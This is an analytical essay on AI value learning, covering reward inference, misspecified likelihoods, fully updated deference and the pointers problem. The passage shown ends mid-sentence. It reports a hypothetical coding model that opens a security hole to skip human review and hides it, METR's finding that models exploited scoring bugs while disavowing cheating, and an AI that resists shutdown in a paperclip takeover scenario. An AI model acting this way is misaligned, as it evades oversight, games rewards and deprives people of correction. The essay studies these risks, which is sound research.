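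On average, learning how people plan worked better than assuming either of the usual models. But a network only approximates planning. When the person planned perfectly, the exact calculation recovered 98% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximation is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. Their results support this for people who make no random errors. For people who do make them, the exact calculation did much worse than the learned network, probably because it didn't allow enough for those errors.

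The network with no starting point shows how little accurate prediction guarantees. After the walls of the grid had changed, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, more than any other version, although its inferred rewards were nearly worthless. The exact calculation predicted only 26% of the moves and recovered almost all the reward. (Many squares have several equally good moves, which keeps these percentages low.)

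### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

*Supervised Reward Inference* drops the behaviour model and trains a network to predict rewards directly. For each training task, the data contain recordings of behaviour and a separate list of situations labelled with their rewards. The labelled situations needn't appear in the recordings. The recordings identify the task, while the labels should cover whatever situations a robot might later reach. Training minimises the average squared error

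$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(g(S, f(T)) - R(S)\big)^2\big]$$

where $T$ is a set of recordings, $f$ summarises them, and $g$ uses the summary to predict the reward $R(S)$ of a situation $S$.

The prediction that minimises this error is the average reward of the situation given the behaviour, $\mathbb{E}[R(s) \mid T]$. A Bayesian learner would calculate the same average from a prior and a likelihood. Suppose a hotel knows the tastes of 100 guests, half of whom love tea and half coffee, and serving a guest's favourite drink earns a reward of 1, while serving the other earns 0. If they behave like the polite guests in the tea example, 15 tea-lovers and 30 coffee-lovers say "tea, please". A third of the 45 guests who ask for tea love it, so the network learns to predict a reward of 1/3 for serving it. The polite robot reached the same figure by Bayes' rule, but here nobody had to specify the likelihoods,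 0.3 and 0.6.

The paper proves that the predicted rewards converge on this average as the number of training tasks grows. A robot that plans with them will then earn as much, on average, as is possible given the observed behaviour, because its expected total reward depends only on the average reward of each situation. A robot that could still ask questions would also need to know how uncertain the prediction is, which the average doesn't show. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, labels that cover every situation the robot might reach, and a network that can represent the right answer and finds it in training, but it assumes nothing about how well people pursue their goals.

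However, behaviour and rewards must come from the same distribution in training and in use. If the hotel's robot moves to a country where guests are frank, it will still predict 1/3 when the right answer is 0.9. It will also be wrong in a hotel where guests have the same manners but 90% of them love tea. The right answer there is 0.27/0.33, or about 0.82, but the network has learned the first hotel's mix of guests along with their manners. A separate behaviour model would let the designer change the prior and keep the likelihood.

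*Supervised Reward Inference* reports near-perfect scores on Shah and colleagues' grids for all twelve kinds of simulated people. The network received each person's whole policy as input and trained on 5,000 examples with known rewards. It matched or beat the learned planner in every case, perhaps because it did not have to approximate anyone's planning.

The other tests used Meta-World, a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point or carry an object to it. A score of 1 means being at the goal throughout, and 0 means being no closer than at the start. In one carrying test, the recorded arm only reached towards the goal and never picked anything up. Robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for robots trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods scored 0 or less. In a reaching test, the recorded arm circled the mirror image of the goal, and the scores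 were 0.93 with inferred rewards and 0.96 with true ones. A network trained on these recordings learns to infer that the goal is on the opposite side, so it would probably infer the wrong goal from someone who pointed straight at it.

The inferred rewards were least reliable in unlabelled situations. Robots sometimes found such situations where the network wrongly predicted a high reward.

### Where the known rewards come from

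In Meta-World, the simulator supplied the 12.8 million rewards in a full training set. A person labelling one situation per second without a break would need about five months to produce that many. Much smaller sets can be enough. In the tests with mirrored recordings, the score for carrying was 0.77 with 320,000 labels and 0.78 with the full set. But with 8,000 labels, the score fell to 0.02 for carrying and 0.50 for reaching.

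Labelling each task with the position of its goal takes far less work. With 80 such labels, the scores were 0.93 for reaching and 0.76 for carrying. But using these labels requires knowing that tasks differ only in the position of the goal, and the robot needs a controller that can already reach any position. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes this as unrealistic for many real tasks. Labelling the best action in each situation would require an expert, and the robot could never do better than that expert.

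In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the rewards for real people, as in Knox and colleagues' delivery game, which used money as a stand-in for reward. The experimenter then roughly knows the participants' goals, although some may mainly want to finish and go home. The experiment shows how people pursue a goal that someone else has given them for an hour. The man who smokes after every meal may handle his own desires quite differently, and if he does, the theorem no longer applies.

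Training a network on smokers requires labels for how much they value a cigarette after dinner. *Supervised Reward Inference* leaves open how to estimate rewards without a simulator, but mentions annotations, preferences and facial expressions as possible sources. These sources are also behaviour. Turning preferences into rewards, for example, usually requires a likelihood such as Bradley–Terry.

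### Does the regress matter?

The designer therefore needs a likelihood to produce the labels that were supposed to replace it. The regress stops when someone accepts some labels without inferring them from behaviour. Those labels then contain the normative assumptions, for example that smoking after dinner is a mistake.

The network learns whatever rule produced its labels. Suppose the hotel doesn't know its guests' tastes, and a clerk labels everyone who says "tea, please" as a tea-lover. The network will predict a reward of 1 for serving tea to anyone who asks for it. The robot now treats every guest as perfectly frank, even though neither the clerk nor the designer has written a likelihood. Labelling a million more guests this way wouldn't change how it treats them. Random mistakes do less harm. If the clerk knows everyone's tastes but mixes up 10% of the labels at random, the predicted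 reward for tea rises from 0.33 to 0.37, and the robot still correctly serves coffee.

The regress is therefore harmless when someone can find out what people want without relying on the behaviour that is hard to interpret. The hotel could put out a self-service buffet and note what guests take when there is no host to be polite to. Inferring tastes from the buffet also requires a likelihood, but a simple one that few people would dispute. The network can then learn the complicated rule for interpreting what guests say. The smoker has no equivalent of the buffet. He lights the same cigarette when only a researcher is watching, and the researcher still has to decide whether he wants it.

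Another hope is that people can label the easy cases and a program can extend their judgements to the hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In one experiment, the method learned to recognise truth from statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then had to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems. Adding conspicuous but irrelevant features to some solutions, such as a character in the prompt who agreed with the solution, made the methods less accurate. With political statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the question was whether the statement was true. The models were small by present standards, so stronger ones may do better, but the labels on the easy cases were all correct and still didn't determine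 which pattern the method would follow.

### What language models know about values

Language models have already learned from an enormous number of human judgements, so they might be able to supply the labels. One reason for optimism is that values are connected. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people never get a chance to show how they feel about most outcomes. Yet anyone can predict that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because most people value their health.

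In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. Suppose that avoiding the flu is worth 10 to her, and she believes that the vaccine lowers her risk from 15% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 10 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 1. In general, the value of an outcome $o$ is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is its value for its own sake, and the impact is the difference it makes to the expected value of a further outcome $x_i$. Inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that Miriam simply finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would then have no reason to predict that she would skip the vaccine if she were already immune.

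If values have this structure, a few labels for basic values could cover many outcomes, including ones that have never happened. But the learner would also need to know what the person believes. De Font-Reaulx reports no experiments, and leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if they smoke only because they wrongly think it is harmless.

Knowing what people value is also different from pursuing it, as Soares pointed out. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalls an earlier worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it didn't know anyone cared about it. Today's language models contain this knowledge, but developers train them on a reward model fitted to people's feedback, including its errors, instead of using that knowledge as the target.

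Dragan imagines a coding model whose reward model has learned to reward code changes that get deployed. Given more freedom, the coding model might create a security hole that lets it deploy changes without human review. It could predict that people would object, which would give it a reason to hide what it was doing. If it instead predicted that people wanted endless code changes, it would have no such reason, so it would be easier to correct.

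METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes real behaviour of this kind in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In its tests, models exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, they disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users didn't want it.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the opposite view, that language models don't separate knowledge from values. It argues that they learn to give answers that are both correct and acceptable, so a model asked to help a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as raw material. This may describe how models answer questions, but it doesn't always describe how they act, since METR's models cheated even though they gave acceptable answers about cheating.

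### Turning that knowledge into a target

A developer could ask a model what people want and train on its answers. Dragan finds this promising but not yet reliable. In one of her examples, a model was asked whether to make people merely believe they are happy if improving their lives would cost too much. Its answer was no when it had to explain its reasoning, and yes when it could reply only yes or no.

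One remedy is to look for answers that support each other. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) take a set of unlabelled claims and search for labels that don't contradict each other, each of which a model can predict from the rest. Logical consistency alone can't distinguish a set of labels from the same set with every label flipped, much as behaviour can't distinguish a reward function from its negative. It therefore can't distinguish "honesty is more harmless than lying" from the reverse. The model's predictions break the tie because it has learned how people use the word "harmless".

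Wen and colleagues applied this to judging which of two chatbot answers is more helpful and harmless. A model trained on its own labels agreed with the majority of four people 68% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on human labels. They also used a reward model fitted without human labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

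When the researchers invented someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, the method did no better than chance, because a private taste can't be inferred from what a model has learned about good poetry in general. The method can therefore find values that are common in human writing, but information about a particular guest's taste in drinks has to come from the guest. Wen and colleagues add that people would still have to write the principles for the assistant to follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

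Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used the same search for moral judgements. On everyday questions, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, the labels agreed with crowdworkers' judgements at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. On a second benchmark, one small model reached 96% on commonsense morality but only 60% on choosing the more pleasant of two situations, where guessing would get about 50%. The largest model scored 82% on the pleasantness task, which is the closest of these tasks to comparing utilities. The second benchmark leaves out cases on which its annotators disagreed, so a high score shows that a model can reproduce judgements people already share.

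A good labeller should also recognise when a question has no agreed answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with liberal and conservative political claims. They wanted methods to be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics, but none of the methods they tested managed this reliably.

A model's own preferences may affect its labels too. For *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers told models to send money with a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts. Every model made more attempts for some recipients than for others. The experiment measured persistence, not labelling, but it gives designers a reason to check whether a model's own values skew how it labels other people's. That check requires some people whose values the designers already know.

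## What the true utility function refers to

To check whether a learner has got someone's values right, a designer has to compare its answer with the "true utility function", a phrase with several meanings. For a woman who would rather walk to work than drive, it may mean what she really values, which puts walking above driving. It may also mean $u^*$, the variable in the learner's model that stands for whichever candidate utility function is correct, or the function the learner ends up maximising once it has its evidence. A designer hopes these coincide, but $u^*$ is a symbol in a program, connected to the woman only by the rule the designer wrote.

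Researchers usually assume what "the true utility function" means. The chess judge's verdict was $u^*$ by definition, and the human in an assistance game is assumed to know the shared reward function. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines the true reward function as the one that a designer could write down in a programming language, given enough time. The designer is uncertain about it only because they haven't done that work yet. On this definition a learner can be wrong, because the designer's preferences exist whether or not the learner finds them. The definition also assumes that the work would lead to a single reward function.

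### The ideal target

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the utility function an agent has at the end of its learning process the agent's *ideal target*. In his example, an agent values chocolate at €8 if the sky is blue and at €5 if it isn't. The sky is blue, so the agent's ideal target assigns chocolate a value of €8. If the agent has never been outdoors and thinks both cases equally likely, it will treat chocolate as worth €6.50 until it learns the sky's color.

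Yudkowsky defines the ideal target either as the utility function for the actual world or as the average function after the agent has updated on all the evidence it could get. These agree if the agent can go and look at the sky. If it could never find out, chocolate would still be worth €8 in the actual world, but the agent would go on treating it as worth €6.50. Since the agent's behaviour depends on the average, that is the more useful definition here. If $E$ is all the evidence the agent could reach, its ideal target is

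$$u_{\text{ideal}}(x) = \sum_u u(x)\,P(u \mid E)$$

This is the earlier reduction to $\bar U$, evaluated at the end of the agent's inquiries. The formula depends only on the prior and the likelihood, which together determine $P(u \mid E)$ for every possible $E$, and on the world, which determines which $E$ the agent gets. The woman's preference for walking can therefore affect the target only through the evidence it produces, and the designer's likelihood determines how strongly that evidence supports each utility function.

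### When the evidence favours the wrong candidate

Suppose the woman, who prefers walking, takes the car out of habit on 60% of mornings. A learner gives equal probability to two candidates, $U_1$, which ranks walking higher, and $U_2$, which ranks driving higher. Its designer has assumed that people do what they prefer 70% of the time. The learner therefore expects her to walk on 70% of mornings under $U_1$ and 30% under $U_2$.

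Each morning on which she drives multiplies the odds in favour of $U_2$ by 7/3, and each morning on which she walks divides them by 7/3. On average, the logarithm of the odds changes each morning by

$$0.6 \ln\tfrac{7}{3} - 0.4 \ln\tfrac{7}{3} \approx 0.169$$

in favour of $U_2$. (The unit for natural logarithms is the nat.) If she walks on 40 mornings out of 100, the learner's odds that she prefers driving are $(7/3)^{20}$, or about 23 million to one. She might happen to walk on 50 or more of those mornings, which would keep the learner from favouring $U_2$, but the chance of that is only about 3%. Nor would a better prior have helped much. A designer who began with odds of a million to one in favour of $U_1$ would still find the learner favouring $U_2$ by 23 to 1.

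The learner made no arithmetical error, and the right candidate was on its list with half of the probability. $U_2$ won because she actually walks on 40% of mornings, which is closer to 30% than to 70%. The relevant measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in Hong and colleagues' bound. If $p$ is how the woman really behaves, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predictions of the two candidates, then over many mornings

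$$\frac{1}{n} \ln \frac{P(U_2 \mid e_1, \dots, e_n)}{P(U_1 \mid e_1, \dots, e_n)} \;\to\; D(p \,\|\, p_1) - D(p \,\|\, p_2)$$

Here the divergences are 0.192 and 0.023, and the difference between them is the 0.169 above.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a general version that also covers infinitely many candidates. When no candidate predicts the data correctly, the posterior concentrates on those whose predictions diverge least from the data. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and all come from the same source, that the prior gives enough weight to the neighbourhood of the best candidate, and that the set of candidates isn't too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by example that giving some prior weight to candidates that fit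 almost as well as the best one isn't enough to guarantee this concentration. These complications don't arise with a short list of candidates, as in the commuting example.

A wrong likelihood can still lead to the right answer. If the woman walked on 55% of mornings, the designer's 70% would be wrong, but $U_1$ would fit better than $U_2$, and the learner would correctly conclude that she prefers walking. Kleijn and van der Vaart give a similar case from ordinary statistics. Someone who fits a curve assuming normally distributed errors will, under suitable conditions, find the right curve even if the errors follow some other distribution. The designer's assumptions about people can therefore be inaccurate, as long as the right candidate's predictions are closer to the truth than its rivals' predictions. But the designer can't check this from behaviour alone, because it requires knowing which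 candidate is right.

These theorems treat the data as given, but a household robot influences what it observes. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes economists' work on learners who have wrong models and whose actions affect the evidence. Many of these learners settle into a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, in which the learner's action is the best one given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the closest fit to the data that this action produces.

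Suppose the robot either warms up the car each morning or puts out the woman's walking shoes. She drives on 80% of the mornings when the car is warm and walks on 80% of the mornings when her shoes are by the door, but the designer's likelihood ignores this influence. A robot that begins by warming the car becomes sure that she prefers driving, and so it keeps warming the car. A robot that begins with the shoes becomes just as sure that she prefers walking. (If it alternated between the two, she would walk half the time and it would learn nothing.)

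*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses a learner with two self-confirming outcomes of this kind. The learner picks its actions partly at random, and the paper gives the probability of each outcome. So a prior and a likelihood may not lead to a single conclusion unless the designer also specifies how the agent gathers evidence.

### Mixing several likelihoods

A designer who doesn't know how strong people's habits are could give the learner several likelihoods, as the tea robot's designer did with frank and polite guests. If likelihood $P_k$ has weight $w_k$, the probability of a series of observations under candidate $u$ is

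$$P(e_1, \dots, e_n \mid u) = \sum_k w_k \prod_i P_k(e_i \mid u)$$

The left-hand side is the probability of the evidence given a candidate, so the mixture is itself a likelihood. The mornings are no longer independent under the mixture, because the early ones carry information about which rule the person follows. But the mixture still fixes in advance what the learner will conclude from any body of evidence, and it can still be wrong. If the designer is also unsure about the weights, the learner can average over different sets of weights, which gives a single set of weights again.

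Mixing can help. Suppose the designer adds a "contrary" rule, under which habit makes people act against their preference 60% of the time. With this rule, $U_1$ predicts that the woman will walk on 40% of mornings, which matches her behaviour exactly. The combination of $U_1$ and the contrary rule therefore eventually beats $U_2$ with the original rule.

Suppose the designer also includes a "careless" rule, under which people do what they prefer only 60% of the time. Under this rule, $U_2$ also predicts 40%. The learner can then explain the woman's behaviour either as a preference for walking with a contrary habit or as a preference for driving with some carelessness, and observing more mornings will not help it tell which is right. If the designer considered carelessness nine times as likely as contrariness, the learner settles at 90% confidence that she prefers driving. The two explanations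 are among Armstrong and Mindermann's compatible pairs, and with mixing, the normative assumption is now in the weights the designer gives the rules.

### Fully updated deference

One hope for value learning is that an agent uncertain about people's values will let them correct it. The robot in the off-switch game waits for the human's decision because it has no other way to find out whether its action is good. Yudkowsky's *problem of fully updated deference* is that an agent that can find this out in other ways has less reason to wait.

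Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with the example of a powerful AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. Suppose the AI can achieve a utility of 1 under any one of these three candidate utility functions, but would then achieve 0 under the other two. If people switched it off and pursued their own aims, they would achieve 0.5 under whichever candidate is right.

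| What the AI does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Picks a candidate and acts on it | 0.33 |
| Lets people switch it off | 0.50 |
| Stays on, finds out which candidate is right at a cost of 0.05, then acts | 0.95 |

The AI resists being switched off only because the last option exists. It resists from the start because it can predict that it will know the answer later.

A designer who tried to remove the last option by making the AI believe that it can't learn the answer from people would also remove its reason to defer. The AI was willing to be switched off only because it expected people to pursue the right candidate, and if they do, it can find out which one is right by watching them. If no observation could ever show which candidate is right, the AI would maximise the average of the three and have no more reason to defer than an agent with a fixed utility function. Yudkowsky adds that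 such an AI also has a reason to resist changes to its prior and likelihood, since a new pair would lead to a different ideal target.

This doesn't matter if the ideal target is what people value, because the AI would then serve them better by staying on, but it does matter if all three candidate utility functions are wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's version, the AI asks people for their favourite colour, hears that it is red, kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips. It treats their attempts to switch it off only as evidence about which of the three candidates is correct.

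Astral Codex Ten also published an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, whose centre at Berkeley developed assistance games. Russell objected that the AI could become certain of such a terrible utility function only if its prior gave probability zero to everything else. But a wrong likelihood can also make the AI almost certain, as in the commuting example, where it reduced the true candidate's probability from one half to about one in 23 million. Yudkowsky replied that the AI doesn't have to be certain, because it stops investigating once further evidence isn't worth the resources needed to gather it, and then acts on whatever average it has reached.

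Russell also suggested that a small error might do little harm. If the AI maximised a slightly wrong function and people still got 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would be much better off than on their own. Yudkowsky expects a far larger error, because he thinks any learning rule people can now state would converge on a function whose maximum destroys everything they value.

Marklund and colleagues define two reference points for an agent's performance that help express this disagreement. The *baseline value* is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and the *orthogonal value* is the value of a simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Russell's slightly wrong AI ends up far above the baseline, while Yudkowsky expects something close to the orthogonal value. Neither estimated how well a realistic learner would do. Astral Codex Ten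 takes the crux to be whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that people can't correct.

Ivan Vendrov has argued that fully updated deference adds little to problems that researchers already knew about. If the AI's candidate utility functions include people's real one and its beliefs are well calibrated, then it is probably right when it concludes that switching it off would be bad by people's own standards, and people should want it to stay on. Vendrov thinks the danger comes from these conditions failing. The prior may leave out the real utility function, or competition may lead developers to select systems for effective action more than for accurate beliefs, producing a very capable AI with badly calibrated beliefs.

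Vendrov's conditions are hard to meet. A prior that covers every computable utility function includes the true one in principle, but it contains no information about how people with a given function behave. The AI's beliefs can be calibrated only if the likelihood is also right.

Christiano replies to Vendrov that the argument was aimed at many researchers' hope that *corrigibility*, a machine's readiness to accept correction, might spare them from writing a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit. These researchers expect to get the prior wrong, or expect that no amount of data will reveal what people value. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about utilities doesn't spare them this work, because the AI interprets every correction using the procedure that may be wrong. Vendrov sets the wrong prior aside as a separate problem, but these researchers wanted corrigibility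 to solve it.

Christiano sees room for optimism if the limit is far off. He reports that Russell thinks cognitive science might keep up with progress in AI, so that the best available prior is always good enough for the AI systems of the time. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a brief period, or if AI takes over much of the cognitive science work.

### Pointing to things in the world

The commuting example assumed that the learner already had the concepts of walking and driving. A more general agent builds its own model of the world as it learns, and the designer has to specify what the utility function refers to before that model exists.

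Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes doing this with specifications that the agent later matches to parts of its model. For example, a utility function could be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The designer supplies John Smith's name, address and physical description, along with some pictures. Once the agent has learned a model, a matching program looks for the structure in it that fits these details.

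This gives the agent a reason to keep its observations accurate. Hibbard shows this in a small world with three hidden on/off variables, two of which the agent can observe. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third, so random guessing would earn 0.5 on average. The agent could overwrite its observations, but then it would lose track of the variable it is trying to match, so its model would predict less utility.

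The method depends on matching the designer's specification to something in the agent's model. Hibbard acknowledges that the specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking, or that it may match several things. The match can also change as the model improves. He leaves the matching algorithms aside and expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write good specifications. That seems reasonable for "John Smith", whom a face and an address could identify, but "healthy" is harder to specify. If the agent's model contains both John Smith's test results and how he feels, the designer's description has to determine how much each counts.

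Designers could instead teach the concept with labelled examples. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, considers a system that first learns a model of the physical world, then learns from labelled recordings which situations in that model count as building a bridge. Because the goal concerns the model and not the camera image, the system has no reason to show its camera a film of a bridge.

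But another hypothesis fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, namely that the goal is to bring about the situations that people labelled as bridge-building when they trained this system. This hypothesis also predicts the labellers' mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 labels and ten are wrong. Even if the intended hypothesis includes the correct error rate of 1%, the labels are about $10^{24}$ times less probable under it than under the rival. Under a simplicity prior, the intended hypothesis would have to be about 81 bits shorter than the rival for the two to be equally probable given the labels.

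More examples of failure wouldn't help, because separating the two hypotheses would require someone to label the same situation as both bridge-building and not bridge-building. Demski suggests asking people to judge imaginary cases in which nobody is labelling anything. The system would then have to describe parts of its model in terms that people understand, which is itself a hard problem.

### Values that depend on people's own models

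In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argues that it is hard even to say what a system should be learning. People care about trees, cars and other people, which they infer from what they see and hear. These are *latent variables*, quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. People also care about the actual state of these things, not just their own estimates. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they will never find out.

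Latent variables belong to a particular model of the world, and some correspond to nothing outside it. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, an AI can't make them happy. It could make the person believe that the ghosts are happy, but that isn't what the person wants.

An AI that uses the person's model of the world will make poor predictions wherever that model is wrong. If the AI uses its own, better model, the things the person cares about may not appear in it. Jacob Steinhardt had warned that the utility function is a latent variable in the AI's model, so errors in that model can distort it. Wentworth adds that the *inputs* to the utility function are latent variables in the human's model, which the designer can't choose.

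Ghosts are an extreme case. Wentworth notes that "tree" refers to a pattern that any good model of the Earth would probably include, because examining one tree teaches you about others. A sufficiently capable AI would presumably also understand what people mean by the word, but Soares noted that understanding what people want is different from pursuing it.

Depression is a more realistic example than ghosts. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, notes that people talk about depression as one underlying condition, while many psychologists believe it is a set of mutually reinforcing symptoms. An AI might model every symptom accurately and have no variable for depression. People who want to be rid of depression would not want the AI to merely persuade them that they were cured, or to use their cruder model of the condition.

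Demski proposes that the AI should use whatever model people would trust to track what they care about. Someone can believe that an excellent psychiatrist judges their depression better than they do, and could believe the same of an AI. The AI would then use its own model with their approval. To build such an AI, the designer would have to specify what counts as evidence that people would trust a model, and so would need another likelihood.

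The proposal also depends on people having a settled view of what to do when their concepts fail. Demski imagines a community whose members explain honesty, diligence and family loyalty as ways of keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned there were no ghosts, they might keep these values for other reasons, give up the values they had justified by the ghosts, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. Demski points out that they might not trust their first reaction, and would want to think carefully before an AI took it as revealing their true values. A commenter objected that few of a real person's values depend on a single belief. That is probably true, but smaller versions of the problem arise whenever someone learns that something they cared about isn't what they thought.

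### Whether there is a single answer

The examples so far have assumed that the woman has a settled preference for walking, which the learner only has to find. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, including interaction with AI. If the robot puts out the woman's shoes every morning, she may come to enjoy walking more. When a robot satisfies her expressed preferences, her satisfaction therefore doesn't show whether the robot is helping her or has changed her preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

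The designer could specify a time at which her preferences count. Demski considers an AI that always serves the person's current preferences. This removes its incentive to change what they want, but the AI may undo tomorrow what it does today, just as people do. An AI that serves the preferences the person had when it was switched on would have a stable goal, but might override what they want later.

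Another option is to define the woman's values as what she would want under better conditions, for instance if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them carefully. This would explain why her habit of driving doesn't count as a preference. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the general view *idealising subjectivism*. It holds that something is valuable relative to a person because that person would value it after some idealisation process. Carlsmith finds the view attractive but doubts that it picks out a single set of values.

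If a robot's utility function is written in a known place in its program, anyone can read what the robot values and check whether a process that makes it better informed has changed those values. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such place, and that their beliefs, desires and habits are thoroughly mixed together. Idealisation is supposed to turn this mixture into a coherent set of values. Since the result defines what the person values, nobody can use the person's real values to check whether the process was good.

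Carlsmith considers several ways to choose the process. One could give the person full information, but the result might depend on the order in which they learned things. A mind able to hold all that information might also be so alien that the original person couldn't understand what it wanted or why. One could let the person's present views about reflection decide, but people are often conflicted about how to reflect too, and this approach would make them infallible about it. Letting their idealised views decide is circular, and far too many processes would qualify by producing views that endorse them. For example, a process that brainwashed someone into making paperclips could also convince them that it had opened their eyes.

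In one of Carlsmith's examples, a person who thinks of themselves as an altruist learns that a certain novel would turn them into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Whether they value their own interests above all or value helping others depends on whether their idealisation includes reading it. They disapprove of the novel now but would approve of it after reading it. Carlsmith doubts that there is always a further fact about which of these reactions is correct.

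Carlsmith allows that different processes of reflection might converge, and that they could agree on a great deal even if they don't. Hardly any version of a person who had reflected carefully would want to spend their life eating bricks, so a learner that inferred this goal would be mistaken by any reasonable standard. Where the versions disagree, he tentatively concludes that the person has to choose, and that in choosing they partly create their values instead of discovering them.

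If he is right, $u^*$ has a definite referent on some questions but not on others. The definition by Marklund and colleagues would have the same problem, because a designer who spent long enough specifying their preferences might arrive at different functions depending on what they read along the way. The learner would still have an ideal target, because applying Bayes' rule here means assuming that exactly one candidate is true. Enough evidence can therefore make the learner almost certain of an answer even where the person's values don't contain one, and the designer's likelihood will have determined that answer.

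To avoid this, a designer could have the learner keep several utility functions, as Benavoli and colleagues recommend for people who can't compare two options. The learner would act on its own only where the functions agree. If the commuter's reflective selves disagreed about walking and driving, it would leave the choice to her. The designer would still have to specify which selves to include.

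## Whether a likelihood is easier to specify than a utility function

The designer of a value learner writes a prior and a likelihood, which together determine the utility function the agent will pursue given its evidence. Some researchers think this is much easier than writing the utility function directly, while others think it amounts to specifying the utility function anyway.

### The case that the problem has only moved

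In a comment on michaelcohen's *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (2023), Shah gives two reasons for doubting that uncertainty about its utility function would make a very powerful AI safe. Writing a distribution that is sure to include the true function is hard, and so is interpreting observations correctly as evidence about utility functions. Shah calls the likelihood "arbitrary and not a fact about the world", and concludes that there is no way to ensure the designer gets it right.

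A weather forecaster who assumes that it rains on 70% of days with dark clouds can correct the figure by counting days, but we can't count how often people who really want tea ask for it until we decide which people really want tea. The forum post *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* makes a similar point about a diner who orders Sichuan hot pot. The order is a fact about the world, but the designer has to supply the "bridging assumption" that the AI uses to infer the diner's preferences from it.

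Vendrov, who defends value learning against the argument from fully updated deference, agrees with Shah here. He thinks utility uncertainty moves all the complexity of alignment into the parts the designer still has to write. He finds it unclear whether this makes conceptual progress or only replaces a hard problem with an impossible one.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a philosophical version of the complaint, which he traces to Hume. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips can learn that it should mine ore, because it can check whether mining leads to more paperclips. To learn its *final* goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, it would need a standard for judging goals, and meeting that standard would then already be its final goal. In a value learner, the prior and the likelihood are that standard. Petersen therefore concludes that Dewey's design,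 as presented in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), "pushes most of the problem back a step".

Petersen still thinks that final goals can be learned, since people seem to learn theirs. When Scrooge comes to value warmth over money, we think his values have improved. Petersen suggests that people learn final goals by making their goals and beliefs fit together, and that coherence is too formal a standard to count as a goal. If so, a designer could write a standard with no values in it. But Petersen acknowledges that a thoroughly coherent Caligula might still want as much suffering as possible, so his argument also relies on beliefs that he expects any superintelligence to hold.

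Christiano suggests a milder criticism, though he isn't sure the critics hold it. Assistance games may be a restatement of the alignment problem, useful for explaining it to AI researchers without talking about killer robots. They would then be an alternative to other statements of the problem, not to proposed solutions. Hadfield-Menell's description of them in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP is compatible with this view. He says they are a way to study how people express goals, and to identify what makes this difficult and how it can go wrong.

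Someone can accept the complaint that assistance games restate the problem and still think the approach worth pursuing. Despite his remark about the likelihood, Shah compares assistance games to the rocket equation, which relates a rocket's change in speed to the fuel it burns. He argues that someone who wanted to reach the Moon should be excited to discover the equation, even with 99% of the work still ahead. A critic replied that the rocket equation accounts for well over 5% of the conceptual work of getting to the Moon, while assistance games probably account for less than 1% of the conceptual work of alignment. Shah put the chance that difficulties with the update rule would eventually doom the approach at about 50%, which, like the other percentages, is a guess.

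### A short rule with long contents

Yudkowsky is one of the approach's main critics, but he also gives perhaps the best reason to think it makes the problem smaller. He finds it plausible that a rule that outputs our values after updating on all the available evidence can be written as a much shorter computer program than the values themselves.

Suppose a hotel has 1,000 guests and serves eight drinks. A list of everyone's favourite takes three bits per guest, or 3,000 bits in all. If each guest has written their favourite on a card, the hotel can replace the list with the rule "serve what the card says", which would be no longer for a million guests. In general, if a rule $F$ turns evidence $D$ into values $V$, then

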